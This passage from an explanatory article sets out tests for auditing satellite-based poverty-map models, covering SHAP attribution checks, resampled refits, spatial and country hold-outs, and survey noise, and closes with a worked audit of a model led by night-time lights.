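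The reply also fails when the agency wants the largest possible gain rather than to reach the poorest people. Suppose a grant would raise the index by 2 points in a village at 20 and by 6 points in a village at 25. A wealth model can rank the villages by wealth but can't predict these gains. Sakamoto and colleagues describe an experiment in Uganda that used satellite images to estimate which neighbourhoods would benefit most from an anti-poverty programme. This was possible because the researchers had data from a randomised trial.

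Choosing what to provide is also a causal question. The Sri Lankan researchers write that their scores "do not identify causes of poverty or estimate how much an intervention would help". They suggest that once the ranking has been validated with current data, officials could use it to decide where to send survey teams or outreach workers, and then rely on recent household evidence and local consultation. People should be able to appeal, and a low poverty score alone should not exclude a household from support.

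## Tests that a bad model would be more likely to fail

An agency that only needs to know which villages are poorest can ignore causes, but it still has to check whether the model ranks villages well. The most useful tests are those that bad models fail much more often than sound ones. The effort estimates below are rough and assume a tree model with about a thousand survey clusters.

| Test | Claim it bears on | Extra work |
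|---|---|---|
| Written expectations | The model relies on sound signals | An afternoon before training |
| Semantic match | Sound signals, if the SHAP values are faithful | A few hours |
| SHAP values for groups of features | The explanation describes the model | Minutes |
| Refits on resampled data | Whether a ranking holds beyond one fitted model | 50 to 100 training runs |
| Marginal against conditional SHAP | The explanation describes the model | Hours |
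| Planted noise or an artificial label | Whether SHAP can recover known drivers | A few training runs |
| Accuracy within urban and rural areas | Sound signals | Minutes |
| Errors where lights and wealth disagree | Sound signals | Minutes with a good list of places |
| Retraining without a feature | Whether the model needs that signal | One training run per group |
| Held-out regions or countries | Sound signals | One training run per region |

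None of these tests can establish that the drivers reveal something true about poverty itself, which takes a causal study design.

### Expectations that can fail

Before training, the analyst writes down one sign, a rough shape and a range of ranks for each feature, along with the results that would count as a mismatch. If either sign would be easy to explain, as with surface temperature, the feature is left out of the verdict. It also helps to write down what a mere town detector would show:

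| Expectation for lights | Sound model | Town detector |
|---|---|---|
| Sign across the country | Positive | Positive |
| Rank | First or second | First or second |
| Shape within towns | Rises with brightness | Flat |
| Shape among lit villages | Rises, perhaps gently | Flat |

Only the last two rows can tell the models apart, so those are the ones to check most carefully.

Cinà and colleagues turn expectations like these into scores. Their procedure, semantic match, tests whether an attribution means what people take it to mean. The analyst states a hypothesis of the form "if A, then B", where A picks out the cases it applies to and B describes the SHAP values expected there. For a wealth model, A could be "the cluster is urban and brighter than the median urban cluster", and B could be "its SHAP value for lights is above the urban average". Three scores then show how well the hypothesis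 holds:

- Validity is the share of cases meeting A that also meet B. For the town detector it would be zero, because every town has the same SHAP value for lights.
- Median distance compares the SHAP values of all cases with those of a reference case that satisfies the hypothesis. A small distance means that the explanations are alike.
- The AUC is the probability that a case satisfying the hypothesis lies closer to the reference case than one violating it. Chance gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

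The researchers first tried the procedure on artificial data, for which they knew the right answer. One feature raised the outcome when a second feature was on and lowered it when the second was off. They expected the first feature to get a positive SHAP value when its own value was negative and the second feature was off. The AUC was 0.99 and the median distance was 0.20. When they left an irrelevant third feature out of the distance, the median distance fell to 0.09 and the AUC fell to 0.92. They concluded that the match was reasonable. The smaller distance is weak support for that conclusion, because leaving out a feature can never increase a distance of this kind.

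Cinà and colleagues ran a more convincing experiment by planting a fault in a model. They biased one language model by training it only on passages with the answer in the first sentence, and trained another on passages with answers spread throughout. In many cases, the first sentence received about half of the SHAP contribution in the biased model, compared with about 10% in the unbiased one.

The two image experiments had no planted fault. In a model that detected vehicles in photographs with 87.6% accuracy, most of the contribution came from the relevant objects, as the researchers hoped. Another model classified a red shape as big or small compared with the shapes around it, and was right 91.5% of the time. However, the red, largest and smallest shapes together generally received less than half of the contribution. Only these three determine the answer, so the researchers concluded that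 the model relied on spurious correlations. That conclusion may be too strong, since finding the largest and smallest shapes requires comparing all of them.

The scores can change with the exact wording of a hypothesis, so an analyst who tries several wordings should report them all.

### Groups, refits and planted features

To deal with near-copies, the analyst reports SHAP values for groups of features, such as lights, roads and phones. For each place, the analyst adds up the SHAP values in a group, then takes the absolute value of the sum. If mean light gets +12 and maximum light gets −4, the group contributes +8. Taking absolute values before adding would give 16.

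Alternatively, the Shapley calculation can treat a whole group of features as one player. In the earlier example with a duplicate measure of brightness, this restores the original 22.5 points for lights. Either method puts lights back ahead of 4G use. A feature fails this test if it ranked first only because competing features had near-copies.

Analysts should decide in advance how to group features and how to summarise each group's importance. Gaebel (2025), in *Strategic Transferability in Poverty Map Inference*, trained boosted trees for six African countries and measured importance with the training program's own score instead of SHAP. Nighttime light features had the highest total importance, but population features had the highest average. A per-feature average understates the importance of groups with many near-duplicate features, so the total is usually the better summary here.

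To test whether a ranking is stable, the analyst resamples the clusters with replacement, retrains the model with a new random seed and recomputes the grouped SHAP values, repeating all three steps 50 or 100 times. If two feature groups swap places in more than, say, a tenth of the refits, the analyst should treat them as tied. Ties will probably be common, since Caraker and colleagues often found unstable rankings. A stable ranking doesn't prove that the model is good, because a model that only detects towns could rank night-time lights first in every refit.

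Comparing marginal with conditional SHAP values reveals features that get credit only because they are correlated with other features. If shops have a large conditional value but a marginal value near zero, an analyst who called them a driver of the model should withdraw that claim. Grouping features makes the comparison practical to compute, because six groups form only 2⁶ = 64 coalitions.

Adding noise features shows how high a useless input can rank. The analyst adds perhaps 20 columns made by shuffling real ones among the clusters, then retrains the model. Shuffling keeps a column's distribution but destroys its relation to wealth. A real feature that doesn't outrank the shuffled columns has no established role in the model, even if its effect has the expected sign. This is a weak test, though, because real features vary smoothly across the map and shuffled ones don't. Random features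 that vary smoothly provide a stricter test, and if they rank high, the model may be using its features partly to memorise locations.

The analyst can also keep the real features but replace the wealth label with an invented one that doesn't depend on lights, for example one computed from road distance and phone use plus random noise. If SHAP still attributes much of the model's prediction to lights, then a high ranking for lights in the plot for the real wealth index is weak evidence that they matter separately from roads and phones. Cickovic and Serafino's simulation, in which correlation distorted the rankings, was a general version of this test. A team that runs the test on its own features can see how much distortion to expect in its own plot.

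### Accuracy where people will use the map

A model's R² can be high nationally but lower within both urban and rural clusters. The analyst should therefore compute R² separately for each group, using that group's average as the baseline, and recompute the SHAP values with reference places from the same group. An R² near zero within a group, or a flat dependence plot for lights, suggests that the model mainly distinguishes towns from the countryside.

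A model with a good R² can also make errors too large for the decision at hand. The model in *Beyond Point Predictions* had an R² of 0.75 on neighbourhoods spatially separate from the training data. Its median 90% prediction interval was 28.7 points wide on the 100-point International Wealth Index. An interval that wide can cover both homes with basic floors and few durable goods and homes with televisions and refrigerators. With a poverty line of 20, the model's point predictions misclassified 20% of the neighbourhoods below the line and 13% of those above it.

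The largest errors are likely in places where lights don't match wealth, such as bright but poor districts. Espín-Noboa and colleagues ran a similar test by splitting their errors by wealth and settlement type. In Sierra Leone, their unweighted model with named features had a typical error of 3.18 index points for rural places in the second-poorest fifth, but 18.07 for urban places in the same fifth. In the richest fifth, the error was 23.20 for rural places and 9.69 for urban ones. This is the pattern to expect from a model that relies heavily on urban status.

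Selecting places by their surveyed wealth exaggerates such errors. If the 22 or so households sampled in a cluster happen to be unusually poor, the cluster will look like a bright poor place and the model will seem to overestimate its wealth. This sampling effect can't be the whole explanation in Sierra Leone, because an image-based model had an error of only 4.54 for the same urban group. But the test sets contained about 62 urban clusters on average, so these figures come from few places. A better test selects places without using the survey, for example from a city's register of slums or a list of gas flares, and compares the average error there with the error elsewhere.

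### Retraining without a feature

The Ugandan ablation showed what a finished model relied on. Retraining without a group of features shows whether the rest of the data contain a substitute. The analyst removes the whole group, retrains the model, and compares accuracy before and after on the same held-out clusters. If removing the top-ranked group barely lowers accuracy, the remaining features can replace it, even though the original model used it.

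Published results suggest that substitutes are common. Gaebel reports a normalised error, the typical error divided by the standard deviation of wealth. An error of e corresponds to an R² of 1 − e², so an error above 1 is worse than predicting the average everywhere. When Gaebel applied a model from Sierra Leone to Uganda, the error was 0.63. Removing one of the four feature groups and retraining raised the error only to 0.64 on average.

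In Espín-Noboa and colleagues' Sierra Leone models, the nine population features alone gave an error of 0.45 (R² of about 0.80), compared with 0.44 (R² of about 0.81) for all the named features. The other features together added only about 0.01 to R², even though someone could give a sensible explanation for any of them. In Uganda, nighttime light alone gave an error of 0.50, compared with 0.47 for all the named features.

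### Holding out regions and countries

If a map will cover places without a survey, the test should too. The analyst leaves out one region or country at a time, trains on the rest and scores the model on the missing one. Gaebel's version trained on a single country and tested on each of the others:

| Country mapped | Error of its own model | Best model from another country | Worst model from another country |
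|---|---|---|---|
| Sierra Leone | 0.43 | 0.51 | 2.53 |
| Liberia | 0.52 | 0.52 | 2.92 |
| Rwanda | 0.58 | 0.63 | 2.66 |
| Uganda | 0.47 | 0.63 | 2.71 |
| Gabon | 0.41 | 1.08 | 1.53 |
| South Africa | 0.74 | 1.24 | 2.34 |

The Gabonese model had the lowest error of any model tested in its own country, but its error in Sierra Leone was 1.56. A model that is accurate in one country may therefore be inaccurate in another. Some of these failures may come from predictions that are consistently too high or too low, because Gabon and South Africa are richer than the other four countries. Such a model could still rank places well, so analysts should report rank correlation alongside the error.

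Training on more countries helped in some places and hurt in others. Using all five other countries lowered the error for Gabon to 0.77 but raised it for South Africa to 1.77. A small local survey may be the better investment. Training on about 100 local clusters was enough to beat the best transferred model in Sierra Leone and Uganda, though it took about 350 in Liberia and Rwanda.

Researchers disagree about whether spatial hold-outs are too harsh. Supporters of spatial hold-outs argue that neighbouring places resemble each other, so a random hold-out tests a model on easy cases. Wadoux, Heuvelink and colleagues (2021), in *Spatial cross-validation is not the right way to evaluate map accuracy*, reject them because the hold-outs can force a model to predict much farther from its training data than the map requires. They recommend testing on a probability sample of the mapped area, in which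 every place has a known chance of selection. According to *Evaluation Challenges for Geospatial ML* (2023), ordinary validation generally overstates performance on spatial data, but spatial validation can understate it when a model fills gaps between known places.

The two sides also measure partly different things. *Assessing the performance of spatial cross-validation approaches* (2023) distinguishes a model's performance on independent data from the accuracy of a particular map.

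Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer (2026), in *Moving beyond spatial and random cross-validation in environmental modelling*, repeated and extended Wadoux and colleagues' simulation, which maps forest biomass in the Amazon. Random hold-outs worked well when training points were spread randomly, but gave overly optimistic scores when the points were clustered. Spatial hold-outs generally gave overly pessimistic scores unless the points were strongly clustered. Both methods gave overly optimistic scores when the model had to predict an entirely new region.

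Linnenbrink and colleagues propose choosing hold-outs whose distances from the training points resemble those of the mapped places. This method was reliable in every setting except the new region. They advise restricting both the map and its accuracy score to places whose features resemble those in the training data.

For poverty maps, the choice of hold-out depends on where the map will be used. DHS teams select clusters at random, with more populous areas more likely to be chosen, so random hold-outs are probably a fair guide to accuracy for the average resident of a surveyed country. They are a poor guide to accuracy in a country without a survey. Holding out whole countries is a better test for that use, but it may still overstate accuracy if the new country is unlike all the surveyed ones.

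### Noisy surveys as the yardstick

All these scores compare predictions with survey averages, which contain sampling noise. If V is the variance of the true values and N is the variance of the noise, even a perfect model would be expected to score only

R² = V / (V + N)

Suppose true poverty rates average 30% and vary between villages with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. If a survey samples 22 households per village, the sampling variance is about 0.3 × 0.7 / 22 = 0.0095, and the variance of the true rates is 0.15² = 0.0225. A model that predicted every true rate perfectly would then have an R² of only about 0.0225 / (0.0225 + 0.0095) = 0.70 against the survey rates.

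Corral, Henderson and Segovia (2025), in *Poverty mapping in the age of machine learning*, tested poverty maps of Mexico against a more credible ground truth. They found that machine learning with satellite-type features did worse than traditional methods, largely because the features predicted poverty poorly. Even when both used the same features, machine learning gave more biased estimates, particularly for the poorest areas.

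The World Bank blog post *Can machine learning help us create a better poverty map?* describes an earlier version of the study. The researchers treated a very large household survey as a census, drew 500 samples from it, and compared each method's estimates with the poverty rates in the full data. Machine learning performed better in this version than in the published one, since boosted trees with good census data could rival traditional maps. Publicly available geospatial data alone did not yield suitable estimates in either version.

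The post also warns that R² and correlation don't reflect systematic bias, which is true of correlation and its square but not of an R² based on squared errors. In the example above, lowering every predicted rate by ten percentage points would reduce the perfect model's R² from about 0.70 to 0.39. Independent survey noise adds the same amount to every model's expected squared error, so the better model should still tend to score higher on held-out clusters. Noisy surveys are therefore more misleading about how good a model is than about which of two models is better.

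Merfeld and Newhouse (2023) found more favourable results for machine learning. They drew samples from household censuses in four countries, added geospatial data and checked the estimates against the full censuses. All three machine-learning methods beat a traditional linear model. The two studies used different countries and benchmarks, and a method can be more accurate overall but more biased in the poorest areas. An analyst without a census can still compare average predicted and surveyed wealth by region and settlement type, because averaging over many clusters removes much of the noise.

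### A simpler model

Some problems with explanations disappear if the model is simple enough to read. Ledesma and colleagues compared linear regression with a random forest in the Philippines:

| Features | R² of linear regression | R² of random forest |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook data | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| Satellite data | 0.44 | 0.59 |
| Map data | 0.00 | 0.49 |
| All three | 0.57 | 0.66 |

With all the features, the linear model's typical error was about 12% larger than the forest's, since √(0.43 / 0.34) ≈ 1.12. The forest had almost no advantage with Facebook data alone. Its advantage was largest with map data, perhaps because the first supermarket in a village is a stronger sign of wealth than the tenth in a city. A linear model might achieve some of the same improvement by using logarithms of the counts.

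In a linear model, each coefficient is the change in predicted wealth when its feature increases by one unit and the others stay the same, whatever the features' starting values. An official can see what the model does from the coefficients, without choosing a value function, and can check a prediction with a calculator, so there is little doubt that the explanation describes the model.

Correlation still makes the coefficients hard to interpret. If two features have a correlation of ρ, the sampling variance of each coefficient grows by a factor of 1/(1 − ρ²), which is about 50 at a correlation of 0.99. The coefficient for 4G use could then turn negative by chance. Lasso and ridge regression, which scored 0.56 and 0.55 in the Philippines, make the coefficients more stable by shrinking them. But lasso may drop a feature that matters, and ridge tends to divide the weight between correlated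 features, so neither shows which of the two matters for wealth. A linear model can also detect towns rather than poverty, so it needs the same accuracy tests.

### An audit of a lights-led model

Suppose a team has trained boosted trees on 1,000 survey clusters, 400 of them urban. R² is 0.74 on randomly held-out clusters, lights have the largest SHAP values and the sign of every feature's effect looks right. An aid agency wants to use the model's poverty map to choose poor villages, including some in a province that the survey missed. All the figures in this audit are invented.

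1. An analyst who hasn't seen the SHAP plots writes down the expectations. The contribution of lights should rise with brightness within towns and among lit villages. The analyst decides to leave temperature out of the verdict because either sign would be easy to explain.

2. R² is 0.45 among urban clusters and 0.20 among rural ones. Sampling noise would limit a perfect model to about 0.93 among the rural clusters, so it can't explain the low score. The agency decides not to choose between villages on the basis of this map. The audit continues because the map might still help to decide where to send survey teams.

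3. The analyst holds out each surveyed province in turn. R² averages 0.61 but falls to −0.30 in a mining province, where floodlit pits make poor settlements look rich. The team removes that province from the map and leaves the unsurveyed one blank, and the agency budgets for a small survey in both.

4. A city register lists slums that contain 30 of the urban clusters. Predicted wealth is 18 points too high there on average, compared with one point in other urban clusters. The agency decides that no urban district will lose aid because of its predicted wealth.

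5. Retraining without lights lowers R² only from 0.74 to 0.73, and predictions for the slums are still 17 points too high because other features also identify towns. The team keeps lights in the model but stops describing them as essential.

6. In 100 refits with grouped SHAP values, lights rank first 96 times, while roads and phones swap places 41 times. The team reports lights as the top driver and the other two as tied.

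7. Shops get an average of 3 points under conditional SHAP but only 0.1 under marginal SHAP. The team removes them from the list of drivers.

8. The analyst invents a wealth label from roads and phones alone and retrains with the same settings. Lights still get 25% of the total absolute SHAP value, compared with 35% in the real model. The team decides not to claim that lights are linked to wealth separately from roads and phones.

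9. The analyst now compares the dependence plot with the written expectations. The contribution of lights jumps at the brightness of a small town and is nearly flat on either side. The sign matches but the shape doesn't, so the team publishes the mismatch and describes the model as mainly separating town from countryside.

10. A linear regression scores 0.72 nationally, 0.38 among urban clusters and 0.15 among rural ones. For the limited use that remains, the team decides that the loss of accuracy is worth accepting for a model that officials can check themselves. The agency uses its map only to decide which districts to survey first, and chooses villages from the new survey data.
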